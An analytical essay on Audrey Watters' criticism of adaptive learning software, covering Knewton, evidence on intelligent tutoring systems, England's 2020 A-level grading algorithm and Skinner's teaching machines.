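# Audrey Watters' "The Algorithmic Future of Education" and Other Writing on AI in Schools before ChatGPT

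## The 2015 talk and its case against adaptive tutoring software

Education technology, or ed-tech, is the hardware and software that companies sell to schools, colleges and learners. Adaptive learning software, one kind of ed-tech, chooses a student's next question or lesson based on the student's earlier answers. Its makers often compare it to a private tutor, a comparison that predates computers. The writer Audrey Watters spent much of the 2010s arguing that the comparison makes the software sound better than it is.

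Watters earned a master's degree in folklore at the University of Oregon in 2000 and began a doctorate in comparative literature there but did not finish it. From 2010 to 2022 she ran the website Hack Education. MIT Press published her book *Teaching Machines: The History of Personalized Learning* in 2021, and since 2023 she has written the newsletter Second Breakfast. Her folklore training shows in how she collects the stories that founders tell about the future of schooling and looks for who told them first.

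Watters (2015) organized her case in *The Algorithmic Future of Education*, a keynote at the e-learning conference NWeLearn on 22 October, under three headings: austerity, automation and algorithms. She posted the full text the same day on Hack Education (2015) and reprinted it in that year's collection, *The Revenge of the Monsters of Education Technology*. Austerity is her word for the withdrawal of public money from education and the pressure to do more with less. Automation is the old hope of handing a tutor's work to a machine. Algorithms are the rules that tutoring software uses to steer students, and they reflect somebody's goals. The three are connected because schools short of money have a reason to want cheap machine teaching. Watters told the audience that all three were political choices rather than inevitable, and that people could make other ones.

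Most of what evidence can settle in the talk falls under automation.

### How the software picks a question

In Watters' description, an adaptive program checks an answer, typically to a multiple-choice question, and follows it with the "next best" question at the right level of difficulty. She added that this takes no very complicated algorithm, because the idea rests on item response theory, a statistical model that dates from the 1950s. She gave no formula, but the simplest version supports her. It fits on one line:

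P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

P is the chance that the student answers correctly. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and P depends only on the gap between them. For a student of ability 0 and a question of difficulty 0, the gap is 0, e^0 is 1, and P is 50%. If the same student gets an easier question, of difficulty −2, the gap is 2, e^−2 is about 0.135, and P is about 88%.

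The program has to estimate the student's ability from the answers. How much a single answer helps is measured by P(1−P), where P is the probability of a right answer. Statisticians call this the information in the question. For the question of difficulty 0 it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For the easy one it is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, because a right answer that was already likely adds little to the estimate. A wrong answer to a question that is much too hard adds just as little. So the program selects a question with a difficulty close to its current estimate, moves the estimate up after a right answer or down after a wrong one, and repeats the process.

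Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Sixteen well-aimed questions give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5. It takes about 38 of the easy questions to reach the same precision. In this setting, "adaptive" mostly means needing fewer questions for the same precision.

Item response theory comes from testing, and it makes measurement more efficient, but the question that reveals most about a student may not be the one that teaches the student most. The formula also has no term for why an answer was wrong, so a student who misread the question gets the same zero as one who cannot add fractions. Watters thought these systems had stayed fairly crude for decades, largely because they relied on multiple-choice tests.

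### Knewton's claims, and what became of Knewton

Watters' main target was Knewton, a New York company founded in 2008 by Jose Ferreira, a former executive of the test-preparation firm Kaplan. Knewton licensed its adaptive engine to textbook publishers. In August 2015 it opened the engine to anyone, so teachers could upload their own videos and quizzes and Knewton would judge how well each item worked for each student. Ferreira said the engine could "semi-read your mind" and called it a robot tutor in the sky, a phrase Watters used for any machine meant to do a tutor's work.

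Hack Education also collected more specific and stranger claims by Ferreira. One was that the platform might find that a student learned concept number 513 best between 8:20 and 9:35 in the morning, from a mix of 80% text and 20% rich media, and infer that the same time and mix would suit a dozen related concepts. In a video on the US Department of Education's website, Ferreira said the company knew "everything about what you know and how you learn best". *Knewton Big Name in Ed Tech Bites Dust* (2019), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, adds a promise from a 2012 White House event that Knewton would tell students what to eat for breakfast to do well on that day's test.

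Watters replied that no peer-reviewed journal had published evidence that Knewton worked, and that someone should ask what "works" means in that claim. Her objection is that Ferreira had the burden of proof and had not met it, which leaves open whether the product taught anyone anything.

The formula allows a rougher check of Knewton's boast that it could say "to the percentile, for each concept" how well a student knew the material. If students' abilities on a concept have a standard deviation of 1 on the formula's scale, a student whom the program places at the 50th percentile after sixteen perfectly aimed questions could easily belong at the 31st or the 69th. Shrinking the standard error to one percentile point would take more than 6,000 questions. Knewton could also use response times and answers to related concepts, so its estimates may well have been more precise than the formula implies.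 But the extra data would have had to close a very large gap, and such a strong claim needed a published test.

Ferreira left Knewton in 2016. Pearson, a large textbook publisher that had also invested in the company, was phasing out their partnership by May 2017, according to an EdSurge report cited in *Knewton Personalizes Learning with the Power of AI*, an essay on Harvard's D3 site. The essay also mentions a "snake oil" reputation that may have held back sales. Knewton turned to selling its own college courseware, Alta, which more than 300 colleges used by the time Higher Ed Dive reported the company's sale. Knewton had raised more than $180 million, according to the book-trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, and it borrowed $20 million in August 2018, according to eLearning Inside's *Wiley Education Acquires Knewton*. The publisher John Wiley & Sons announced in May 2019 that it would buy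 Knewton's assets.

Wiley completed its purchase of Knewton on 31 May 2019, according to its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, John Wiley & Sons' *Form 10-Q* (2020). It did not disclose the price, but the accounts set a rough ceiling. Wiley spent $73.2 million on acquisitions in the three months to July 2019, including about $55.9 million on another courseware firm, zyBooks. That leaves about $17 million for Knewton and anything else Wiley bought in those months. Publishers Lunch quoted EdSurge as saying that bidders had discussed prices "in the $10 million range". By either figure, Wiley paid less than a tenth of what Knewton had raised.

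It is tempting to read the sale as a verdict on the software. I would be a weak one.

The sale is weak evidence about how well the software taught. In EDUCAUSE's *Audrey Watters on the History of Personalized Learning*, a podcast interview about her book, Watters herself said that proof a product works is not what gets schools to adopt it. If she is right, poor sales are not evidence of bad teaching, though the collapse is evidence against the boasts and the valuation.

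### A century of machine tutors

Watters also argued that Knewton's "breakthrough" was old. In 1924 Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, showed colleagues an "Automatic Teacher" made from typewriter parts. A window displayed a multiple-choice question, the student pressed one of four keys, and in teaching mode the machine didn't move to the next question until the student got the current one right. Pressey's machine tested material that students had already met, while B. F. Skinner's later machines introduced new material in small steps. In 1958 Skinner too compared the effect to that of a private tutor. In 1966 Patrick Suppes of Stanford predicted that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have a tutor as responsive as Aristotle was to Alexander the Great. Suppes and Richard Atkinson built a computer system that taught reading and arithmetic in Palo Alto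 and in rural Kentucky and Mississippi, and in 1967 they founded a company to sell such systems. At the University of Illinois, Don Bitzer developed PLATO, which had a touch screen with graphics and a programming language, TUTOR, in which anyone could in principle write lessons. Pearson later acquired both Suppes's software and NovaNet, a network based on PLATO, and then invested in Knewton, so Watters connects Knewton to these earlier systems through company ownership as well as ideas.

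The line from Pressey and Skinner to Knewton is convincing as a history of one ambition and one question format, but less so as a history of the technology. Watters granted that Pressey's and Skinner's students could change only their speed, while Knewton assembled different material for different students. A second break came in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers began to model the misconceptions, or "bugs", behind students' errors. In 1982 D. Sleeman and J. S. Brown coined the name "intelligent tutoring system" for software that models what a student knows and gives feedback on the steps of a solution as well as the answer. This break matters more for the evidence, because Watters called both these systems and Knewton "robot tutors", and the two have had quite different results in experiments.

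### What the experiments found

The case for tutoring of any kind relies on the work of Benjamin Bloom, an education psychologist who reported in 1984 that the average tutored student scored about 2 standard deviations above the average student in a conventional class of 30. A difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, is called an effect size. An effect size of 2 would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 98th percentile. Bloom also recognized that one tutor per child costs more than most societies can afford, and this expense made a mechanical tutor look like the answer.

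Watters contrasted Bloom's findings with a 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, quoting its effect sizes of 0.79 for human tutors and 0.76 for intelligent tutoring systems. VanLehn had pooled experiments and sorted the software by how finely it interacts with the student. With an answer-based tutor, the student works on paper, types in the answer and gets feedback on it. A step-based tutor compares each step with a stored list of expected steps, both correct and mistaken, and offers hints. A substep-based tutor can also discuss the reasoning behind a step. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) lists the average effects compared with no tutoring. The last column converts each into the percentile that an average untutored student would reach with that tutoring.

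| Type of tutoring | Effects pooled | Average effect size | Share statistically reliable | From 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 165 | 0.31 | 40% | 62nd |
| Step-based software | 28 | 0.76 | 68% | 78th |
| Substep-based software | 26 | 0.40 | 54% | 66th |
| Human tutors | 10 | 0.79 | 80% | 79th |

The 0.76 that Watters quoted therefore applies only to step-based tutors. She described adaptive learning as software that marks a multiple-choice answer and picks another question, which is closest to the first row. On that reading, VanLehn's review supports Knewton much less than the talk implied, and it supports the better academic systems rather more than the phrase "robot tutor" suggests.

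The averages for human tutors (0.79) and step-based software (0.76) don't establish a tie, because they come from different sets of experiments. VanLehn still took the near tie seriously enough to title a lecture that November *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011). In ten direct comparisons, human tutors did better than step-based software by 0.21, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile, though only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable. The table's averages are also misleading for substep tutors. Their average is barely half that of step-based tutors, but they did slightly better in direct comparisons, by 0.16. VanLehn concluded that gains level off once software responds to each step, and that conversation about the reasoning adds little. The direct comparisons fit that conclusion fairly well.

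Part of the drop from 2 to 0.79 may reflect a different comparison. VanLehn's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013), defined "no tutoring" as instruction that teaches the same content without a tutor. Bloom's figure came from comparing four weeks of human tutoring with a classroom, as VanLehn (2008) noted in earlier slides. Still, the average of 0.79 across ten pooled effects suggests that Bloom's number is a poor guide to what an ordinary human tutor achieves. Ed-tech companies that promise "two sigma" are promising something human tutors do not reliably deliver.

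Even with the caveats, these results are hard to reconcile with Watters' answer of "Not really" when she asked whether robot tutors had seen a major breakthrough since the 1980s. A program that achieves most of a human tutor's measured effect goes a long way toward solving the problem Bloom posed, particularly since, as VanLehn pointed out, an intelligent tutor is expensive to write but costs almost nothing for each extra student. To her credit, Watters reported the numbers that count against her answer and conceded that such tutors might be almost as effective as people.

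Watters responded by questioning how the software's success was measured. She quoted Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, who argued that the most important mathematical skills are finding the problem in a messy situation, modeling it and defending a solution, and that these are "nearly impossible to test using computer graded systems". Most of what the software can assess is computation, which computers already do better than people. She also quoted Ronni Rosenberg, another MIT researcher, who complained in a 1987 review that the makers of intelligent tutors assumed a single top-down way of learning and often tested their systems with poor controls or not at all.

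If Reich is right, the near tie covers only the part of the subject that the software can handle, and whatever else a human tutor teaches goes unmeasured. A version of this claim has good support. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 controlled evaluations, found a median effect of 0.66 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. But the gains were much larger on locally developed tests, which matched what the software taught more closely, than on standardised ones.

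Reich's objection goes too far if it covers step-based tutors as well as multiple-choice drill. VanLehn's example, an algebra tutor, has students label the columns of a table, define axes and plot points, which is at least some of the work of building a model. VanLehn argued that experts must be able to list the good steps in advance, a limit that is narrower than Reich's and harder to dispute. Such a tutor could check the physics in an essay on why the sky is blue, but for an essay on why the blues are popular, it could help only with the mechanics of writing, since nobody can anticipate the argument. Rosenberg's complaint about testing has become weaker, given how many controlled experiments reviewers were able to pool by 2011 and 2016. But an average effect size cannot settle the complaint about a single way of learning.

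It is also the complaint Watters cared about more. Her alternative came from Seymour Papert, the MIT professor who wrote *Mindstorms* (1980). Papert saw that schools mostly used computers to put children through exercises, give feedback and hand out information, and he called this "the computer programming the child". He wanted the child to program the computer and build knowledge by making things with it. An adaptive tutor does not bring that closer, however high its effect size. But Watters offered no trial of Papert's approach, so she held Knewton to a standard of evidence that she did not apply to his alternative. Someone who thinks fluent algebra is a good enough goal for an algebra course can accept everything Papert said about children and still buy the tutor.

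Watters did not accept Papert's ideas uncritically. In a speech for a panel that June, Watters (2015) called Papert naive for expecting computers to liberate learners, and argued that networks had moved control of classroom machines from the individual teacher to the district office. The final slide in the deck that Watters posted for the October talk gives the computer programming the child as Papert's description of what to avoid.

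## Opacity and power: whose goals the software serves

Papert worried about what the machine did to the child. Watters also asked who had bought and sold it and what each hoped to gain. She traces the answer from public budgets to a student in a remedial math course.

### From budget cuts to the "robot"

In the October 2015 keynote on Hack Education, Watters compared the share of revenue that three public universities got from their states in 1987 and in 2012. At Washington State University the share fell from 52.8% to 32.3%, at Boise State from 64.7% to 30.3%, and at the University of Oregon from 35.8% to 9.3%.

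The state's share of revenue can fall without a cut, because tuition and other income can grow while state money stays flat. If state support had kept pace with inflation, Washington State's total revenue would have had to grow by about 63% in real terms to produce those figures, which is believable over 25 years. Oregon's would have had to almost quadruple. The evidence that state funding fell in real terms is therefore strong for Oregon and weaker for Washington State, though at all three universities sources other than the state came to cover much more of the cost.

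Watters took the demand to "do more with less" as code for using software to save labor. In a talk in Madison that August, also on Hack Education, she quoted Skinner's promise from the 1950s that a teacher with machines "may teach more students than heretofore", which means the saving comes from bigger classes. But she noted in October that early computer tutors had cost schools more than human teachers did, which complicates the link between tight budgets and software. A promise of savings can still persuade schools to buy software that saves them nothing. Watters offered no data on whether the universities with the steepest falls bought the most software, so the link is plausible but unproven.

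Software that administrators buy will tend to serve administrators. Watters listed some likely goals, such as better graduation rates, better attendance, and finding classes that students will easily pass. Her examples included Civitas Learning, which claimed to spot potential drop-outs, and Degree Compass, which recommended college courses. She granted that students may share these goals, but held that they differ from learning. For example, a student might barely pass a hard statistics course but learn a great deal from it, while a program designed to raise pass rates will recommend something easier. Vendors also have their own goals, such as more clicks, which they can present to investors as "engagement".

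Watters inferred all this from who pays. She wrote that we can "surmise" what feeds the algorithms, and she did not examine how different goals were weighed against each other in any particular product.

Watters also argued that a recommendation can feel like a choice when someone has already narrowed the options. Netflix might offer a fan of *Thor* the new *Daredevil* series, but it would not suggest a *Black Panther* comic, and it could not offer the DC animated series because its license to stream them had run out. She asked what the equivalent in education would be and left the question open. One answer is Knewton's engine. While only textbook publishers could license it, the engine presumably chose among the lessons those publishers supplied, however well it modeled the student.

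A writer for *Slate* had told Watters that adaptive software looked promising for a developmental math course at a community college, and she asked why students who were already struggling should be the ones taught by a machine that, in her words, "does not care". This is the main moral objection in the talk, and there is a fairly good reply to it. In the MetaFilter thread *Algorithmic Education vs Indie EdTech* (2016), a commenter whose university taught remedial algebra with such software disliked handing teaching to a company, but pointed out that the alternative was often a bored, irritated graduate student who didn't know how to teach the subject. Some students loved the software, and others spent two months stuck on the first topic. Whether poor students are worse off with the software depends on the teacher they would otherwise have had. Watters would probably answer that austerity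 is why they would not have had a good one, and experiments on tutoring software cannot settle that.

In the Madison talk, Watters also objected that students receive no pay for the data and writing that feed the algorithms of Turnitin, Blackboard, Knewton, Pearson and Google. She called this free labor, and has since made a related complaint about universities that build chatbots from course material. Her best example is Turnitin, which checks essays for plagiarism against a huge store of earlier ones. In Hack Education's *Robot Teachers, Racist Algorithms, and Disaster Pedagogy* (2020), a talk she gave to a university class that September, she noted that the company had sold for $1.75 billion the year before and asked how much of that price was for the essays.

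"Labor" is a slightly awkward word here, since students would have written the essays anyway. The stronger complaint is about consent. In 2008, a judge ruled that Turnitin had not infringed students' copyright because they had agreed to its terms of service. Watters replied that a student whose professor requires the software has no real choice but to click "I agree".

### Black boxes, and what opening them would do

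Watters summed up the argument in a much-quoted sentence in "Identity, Power, and Education's Algorithms": algorithmic education will probably "re-inscribe the power relations that are already in place", both inside and outside schools. The essay first appeared in *Identity, Education and Power* in February 2016, and Hack Education (2016) reposted it in May.

The essay began with Twitter, which was reportedly about to replace its newest-first timeline with one sorted by an algorithm. Watters expected the change to amplify powerful voices. She cited figures from Leslie Miley, a former engineering manager there, showing that 27% of African Americans and 25% of Hispanic Americans used Twitter, but the two groups together made up 3% of its engineering and product staff. She then turned to schools, which had long sorted students by age or "aptitude", and asked whether software that builds profiles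 would amplify old discrimination and make it harder to see. One of her examples was Impero, whose software British schools were trying out to scan students' internet use for signs of Islamic radicalism. She asked how the company defined "at risk" and what happened to the data on everyone else, and answered each question with "We don't know."

The law professor Frank Pasquale calls a system a "black box" if people can observe its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Watters used the term throughout these years, but she changed her mind about the remedy, or at least about how much to expect from it. In October 2015 she wanted more "algorithmic transparency" but doubted in the same sentence that seeing the code would do much good, because she was not "a math person". She proposed asking about the makers' culture, values and goals instead. In 2018, on a panel at the Network for Public Education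 conference in Indianapolis, she told parents and teachers to demand transparency in all software that public bodies use. In that talk, published on Hack Education, she also mentioned a New York City task force on automated decisions, which she hoped would cover the algorithm that assigned places in the city's high schools.

In the same talk she said that all algorithms are biased, partly because biased people build them and partly because their data come from biased institutions. This complicates the demand for transparency, because if the bias comes from the data, code that looks fair can still produce unfair results, and outsiders would need the data and a breakdown of the results by group to find out. And if every algorithm is biased, calling one biased doesn't help anyone choose between them. It is more useful to ask whether a given system treats people worse than the available alternative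 would.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that English students take at about 18, and the grades largely decide who goes to which university. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government canceled the exams and told the regulator, Ofqual, to produce grades without them. Watters discussed the outcome in her September talk. The case is an unusually good test of her views because Ofqual published its method in a report of more than 300 pages, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

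Teachers sent in a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students from best to worst. For most classes Ofqual then set the teachers' grades aside and kept the ranking. It worked out how many of each grade the school should get, and dealt them out from the top of the list. The number came from this formula:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (forecast for this year's students − forecast for past students)

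The past share is the proportion of the school's students who reached a given grade in recent years, usually the last three. The two forecasts estimate how this year's students and their predecessors would do if each group followed the national pattern for students with the same results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The match rate is the proportion of students whose GCSE results Ofqual could find. In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past students had earned an A*, the top grade. The forecasts were 6.5% for this year's students and 5.2% for their predecessors, and the match rate was 0.89. The predicted share is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. In a class of 35 that is 2.75 students, so the three at the top of the list get an A*.

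Suppose a school enters 20 students a year and its best grade in the past three years was a B. If this year's class has the same GCSE results as earlier ones, the bracket is zero and so is the predicted share of As. The best student gets a B, however highly the teachers rate that student's work.

The bracket helps an exceptional student somewhat, but less than one might expect. Suppose Ofqual has everyone's GCSE results, and one of the 20 students is in the top tenth of the country at GCSE, where earlier classes had someone in the fifth tenth. In Ofqual's example, the national chance of an A* is 36.1% for the top tenth and 0.5% for the fifth, so the class's forecast rises by about a third of one A*, which rounds to none. The chances of an A or better are 78.6% and 6.7%, so that forecast rises by about 0.7 of a student, which rounds to one. A student whose teachers expected an A* now gets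 an A, though a last step adjusted grades nationally and could move students close to a boundary. Rounding could also hurt students at the bottom. The London Review of Books (2020) explained that a school where nobody had failed in three years might still have to fail someone, because a fraction of a student was enough to require a fail.

On 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' assessments, 58.7% matched them and 2.2% were higher. Ofqual had a serious reason for lowering grades, because teachers had been generous and their assessments would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools had also been more generous than others, and Ofqual argued in its summary that accepting every grade would have rewarded students for having optimistic teachers. But students protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government replaced the calculated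 grades with the teachers' assessments.

Watters told her class that the model was more likely to move private-school students up. The published figures support a weaker version of this claim: hardly anyone moved up, but private schools had more classes that were too small for the statistical model. Ofqual measured class size by an average that combined the current year's entry with those of past years. With three years of past results, a class that had stayed at three students a year kept its teachers' grades, while the model alone set the grades for a class that had stayed at ten or more. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on 2019 at independent schools, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges. This could happen without anyone favoring private schools, because Ofqual had a sound statistical reason to trust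 teachers in tiny classes, and the schools with such classes were disproportionately expensive ones.

Ofqual also tested for bias by ethnicity, sex and income by checking whether the gaps between groups were about the same as in earlier years. They were, so it found no evidence that its process had introduced any bias. For example, 17.7% of Black students' grades were an A or above, against 25.5% of white students', compared with 16.4% and 24.7% in 2019. This was a reasonable test for a regulator told to imitate canceled exams. But the model passed because it preserved existing gaps, which makes it a very literal example of Watters' point about re-inscribing existing relations.

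### Secrecy or the wrong goal?

Ofqual published so much that the harm is hard to blame on a black box. Watters herself told the class that a simple formula was involved, one somebody could have run in a spreadsheet, and no complex machine learning. Sherwood (2020), in *CAGs rule OK*, called the episode a "catastrophic failure in decision-making" rather than in statistics, and the *London Review of Books* also traced the problems to political decisions at the outset.

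HEPI's *Have teachers been set up to fail?* (2020) complained in June that Ofqual and the exam boards had still not set out in full how the grading method would work. According to Jones and Safak's *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* (2020), Ofqual held back the exact model until results day. When the Royal Statistical Society offered independent experts, Ofqual wanted them to sign a five-year non-disclosure agreement. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* quotes Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the society, blaming the lack of transparency for "significant distress".

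Critics found the model's weak points within days of getting the report. In tests on 2019 data, the model predicted the right grade about 60% of the time on average. Sherwood compared its 61% accuracy in A-level math with a figure of 96% for the reliability of ordinary exam grades, though in history the model's 68% was higher than the exam's 56%. Duong's *How bad were Ofqual's grades* showed that the model was less accurate for smaller groups. In biology, the risk of a wrong grade rose from about 35% in a group of 49 students to 45% in a group of 24. Even these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. No teachers' rankings existed for 2019, so Ofqual ranked the students by their real exam marks, which are much better information than the model would have in use.

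On 23 March, the education secretary told Parliament that grades should follow a similar pattern to other years. Jones and Safak were therefore not quite right that the public had to wait until August to learn that the goal was to hold down grade inflation. Anyone who asked Watters' 2015 question about the makers' goals could have had an answer five months earlier and worked out that some students would lose grades if teachers were generous. But to learn which students would lose grades, or how often the model would be wrong about them, outsiders needed the formula and the accuracy tables.

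The case supports both of Watters' positions, but it corrects her reason for doubting disclosure. It did not matter much whether she could read the code herself, because statisticians and at least one determined parent could read the method. If they had been able to read it in April, ministers would have had time to choose something else. Disclosure on results day mostly helped people explain what had gone wrong.

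### Was the bias there already?

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, read the September talk and objected that schools already do all this without AI. Elite universities admit more students from private schools, he wrote, and human exam proctors look at darker-skinned students with more suspicion. He agreed that algorithms magnify and weaponize the bias, but argued that removing them would return everyone to a system that was already unfair. He wanted AI used to expose and redress prejudice, a possibility he thought Watters usually neglected.

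The A-level reversal gives him some support. Even after the return to teachers' grades, a school's past results still lowered some strong students' grades, because their teachers had marked them down in advance to keep submissions close to those results. As Sherwood noted, those students probably could not appeal.

The *London Review of Books* describes an older case. In 1979 St George's Hospital Medical School in London began screening applicants with a program that agreed with its human selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, partly because it copied the panel's prejudices. It marked down applicants with "non-European-sounding" names and shut out as many as sixty a year on that basis. The school scrapped the program after someone alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986. Yet while the program was running, St George's accepted a higher proportion of non-European candidates than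 other medical schools, which may well have had worse prejudices that nobody had written down.

Watters' texts contain a better reply than Downes allows for. She agrees with Downes that schools were unfair before computers. In the 2018 talk she said that American public education had never had a golden age of equitable schooling, and she called algorithms biased because they learn from biased institutions. In 2016 she worried that software can repeat an old judgment on a much larger scale, behind a claim of objectivity, in a form that the person it affects cannot inspect. Anyone who wants to use an algorithm to expose prejudice, as Downes does, needs the access that Watters demanded in 2018. Downes is still right that she wrote far more about what such systems hide than about what they could reveal.

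A Swedish case that Watters linked to in May 2026 shows what happens when nobody gets that access. In 2020 the city of Gothenburg assigned children to schools with an algorithm that measured distance in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the city. Some children got places at schools that were close on the map but a long journey away. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, challenged the placements in court and lost. The court expected her to prove that the system had broken the law, but she did not have the code.

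Ofqual's critics had the formula, the error rates and a breakdown of results by type of school. Thousands of families were also angry and the government was nervous, so publication alone does not explain the reversal in four days. Kronblad could point to the bad placements but could not show how the system had produced them. Publishing the code would have helped her, as would a rule requiring the city to prove that its system was lawful. Under that rule, no parent would need to read code.

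## Behavioural control: from Skinner's teaching machine to classroom apps

Budgets explain why a college might buy tutoring software. To explain why the software works the way it does, Watters went back to B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who taught pigeons to play ping-pong and believed children could learn arithmetic by the same method.

### Pigeons, then pupils

The method is operant conditioning, or shaping behavior by rewarding the wanted response. Ivan Pavlov had already taught dogs to salivate at the sound of a bell, but salivating is a reflex, and Skinner wanted to train voluntary actions. In his "Skinner box", a pigeon received a food pellet when it pecked a plate, and it then pecked more. To teach something a pigeon seldom does unprompted, such as turning in a full circle, the trainer first rewards a slight turn and then only bigger ones. Behaviorists define reinforcement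 by its effect, so a treat counts only if it makes the behavior more frequent.

During the Second World War, Skinner trained pigeons to steer a missile by pecking at the target they saw through its window. In a June 2018 talk on Hack Education, Watters described how the birds kept pecking when Skinner fired a pistol beside their heads and whirled them in a centrifuge. The military never used them in combat.

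Skinner turned to schools in the fall of 1953, after watching his daughter's fourth-grade arithmetic class. *The Engineered Student*, an excerpt from Watters' book *Teaching Machines*, recounts that he was bothered that the children had to wait a day to find out whether their answers were right, and that quick and slow students had to work at the same pace. At a conference in Pittsburgh the next March, he estimated that arithmetic in the first four years of school needed about 25,000 reinforcements and that a classroom could supply only a few thousand, according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 12*. A professor of education in the audience muttered, "He's kidding." Skinner later admitted that the 25,000 was a guess.

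### Programmed instruction

In *Teaching Machines*, an article in *Science*, Skinner (1958) explained how a machine would make up the difference. Someone first breaks the subject into "frames", each small enough for almost any student to manage. Six frames teach a child to spell "manufacture". The child copies the word from a sentence about chair factories, then copies the part it shares with "factory", then the part it shares with "manual". In each of the next two frames, the child fills two gaps with the same letter. In the last frame, the child writes the whole word with no letters given, and by then has probably learned it without making a mistake.

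On the machine for older students, the student writes an answer on a strip of paper and lifts a lever, which moves the answer under a transparent cover and uncovers the correct one. If the two match, the student pushes the lever sideways and that frame does not come back. The other frames repeat until the student has answered them all correctly. Skinner insisted on written answers because multiple-choice questions need plausible wrong options, and he thought these strengthened the responses a teacher wants to avoid.

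Four grades of spelling would take 20,000 to 25,000 frames, and Skinner expected children to finish them by working fifteen minutes a day. With 180 school days a year, that is about one frame every half-minute.

Skinner thought most children worked mainly to escape low marks, ridicule or a trip to the principal. He considered a school system a failure if it could make students learn only by threatening them. On the machine, he expected students to succeed at nearly every step and move at their own speed. A C would mean only that a student was halfway through the course and could still get an A. Even with bigger classes, teachers would work shorter hours and have fewer chores, and they could ask society for better pay.

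In 1958 Skinner had little evidence that his teaching machine worked. Nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe students had completed about 1,400 frames of a course on human behavior, and they reported learning much more than usual, in less time and with less effort. But Skinner gave no results for a comparison group, and nobody examined the students on the material. Sidney Pressey, who had tried to sell a teaching machine decades earlier, had already written to warn him. Pressey's students learned very rapidly on the machine, but when he gave them some of the same material a week later in a slightly different context, they had retained very little of it.

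### What Watters made of the pigeon

Watters adopted the pigeon as the emblem of her site in December 2014. In an essay on Hack Education that month, she traced ed-tech to the Skinner box and to an earlier puzzle box that Edward Thorndike had built to study how animals learn. In a September 2016 talk on Hack Education, she extended the claim to current products. She granted that most educational psychologists had dropped Skinner's theories, but said that computer technologies were "shot through with behaviorism", pointing to badges, notifications, real-time feedback and gamification (the use of points and prizes borrowed from games).

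In her June 2018 talk "Pigeons, Operant Conditioning, and Social Control", Watters called personalized learning "essentially pigeon training with a snazzier interface", and her subject had widened from school to society. In the mid-1960s Sargent Shriver, who ran Lyndon Johnson's anti-poverty office, had wanted to use operant conditioning in the War on Poverty. Nothing came of it, but Watters objected to the premise because it blames poverty on poor people's behavior and does not address its social causes. That October, in a talk to a University of South Florida class published on Hack Education, she called Skinner, who died in 1990, "one of the most important theorists of the 21st century". She added that nobody could understand the history of ed-tech without realizing that Skinner had won and Seymour Papert had lost.

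Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) gave Watters a wider context for the argument. Zuboff holds that Google, Facebook and others collect data on what people do to predict and steer it for profit, and she traces the method partly to Skinner. In *Education Technology and The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Watters applied this to schools, which Zuboff said little about, and concluded that personalized learning is "fundamentally about conditioning and control". But she disagreed with Zuboff's dating of the new system to Google's advertising business in the early 2000s, replying that behavioral technology was already big business in the 1950s and 1960s. She also doubted that the companies could guarantee the outcomes they were selling.

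In a 2020 talk to an educational psychology class at San Jose State, posted on Hack Education, Watters said that "behaviorism won." She also joked that after years of reading Skinner she saw behaviorism everywhere. The joke is fair, because across these texts she does not separate where ed-tech came from, how it works and what it does to people, and the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

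### Where ed-tech came from

Programmed instruction did come out of the pigeon laboratory. Skinner called it "a technique taken directly from the operant laboratory", as quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 1*. Behavior analysts, the psychologists who carry on his work, agree. Elcoro reviewed Watters' book for their main experimental journal in 2024, and the abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Why history matters*, traces teaching machines to the same research. Elcoro also added more on lesser-known figures such as Susan Meyer Markle. Skinner had credited her in 1958, as Susan R. Meyer, with helping to prepare the arithmetic frames.

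Skinner's influence also reached computers. In *Audrey Watters. Teaching Machines*, Reich (2022) quotes a 1980s writer who saw a "Skinnerian approach" in the educational software of the time, especially grammar drills. Reich thinks recovering this link is perhaps the most significant achievement of Watters' book.

The case for Skinner's influence is weaker for later products. Watters partly conceded this in October 2018, when she traced them to Skinner "perhaps not directly, but certainly indirectly", through his fame and his constant presence in the popular press. Such influence is hard to prove and almost impossible to rule out. In Culture Digitally's *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?* (2020), the anthropologist Shreeharsh Kelkar proposed a different influence, behavioral economics, which studies how people's choices go wrong. Many software designers draw on it and see themselves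 as arranging options so that users can do what they already want to do. Kelkar found this attitude among engineers who built massive open online courses. The two traditions do mix. Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a manual for making habit-forming products, credits behavioral economics but takes its "variable rewards" from Skinner.

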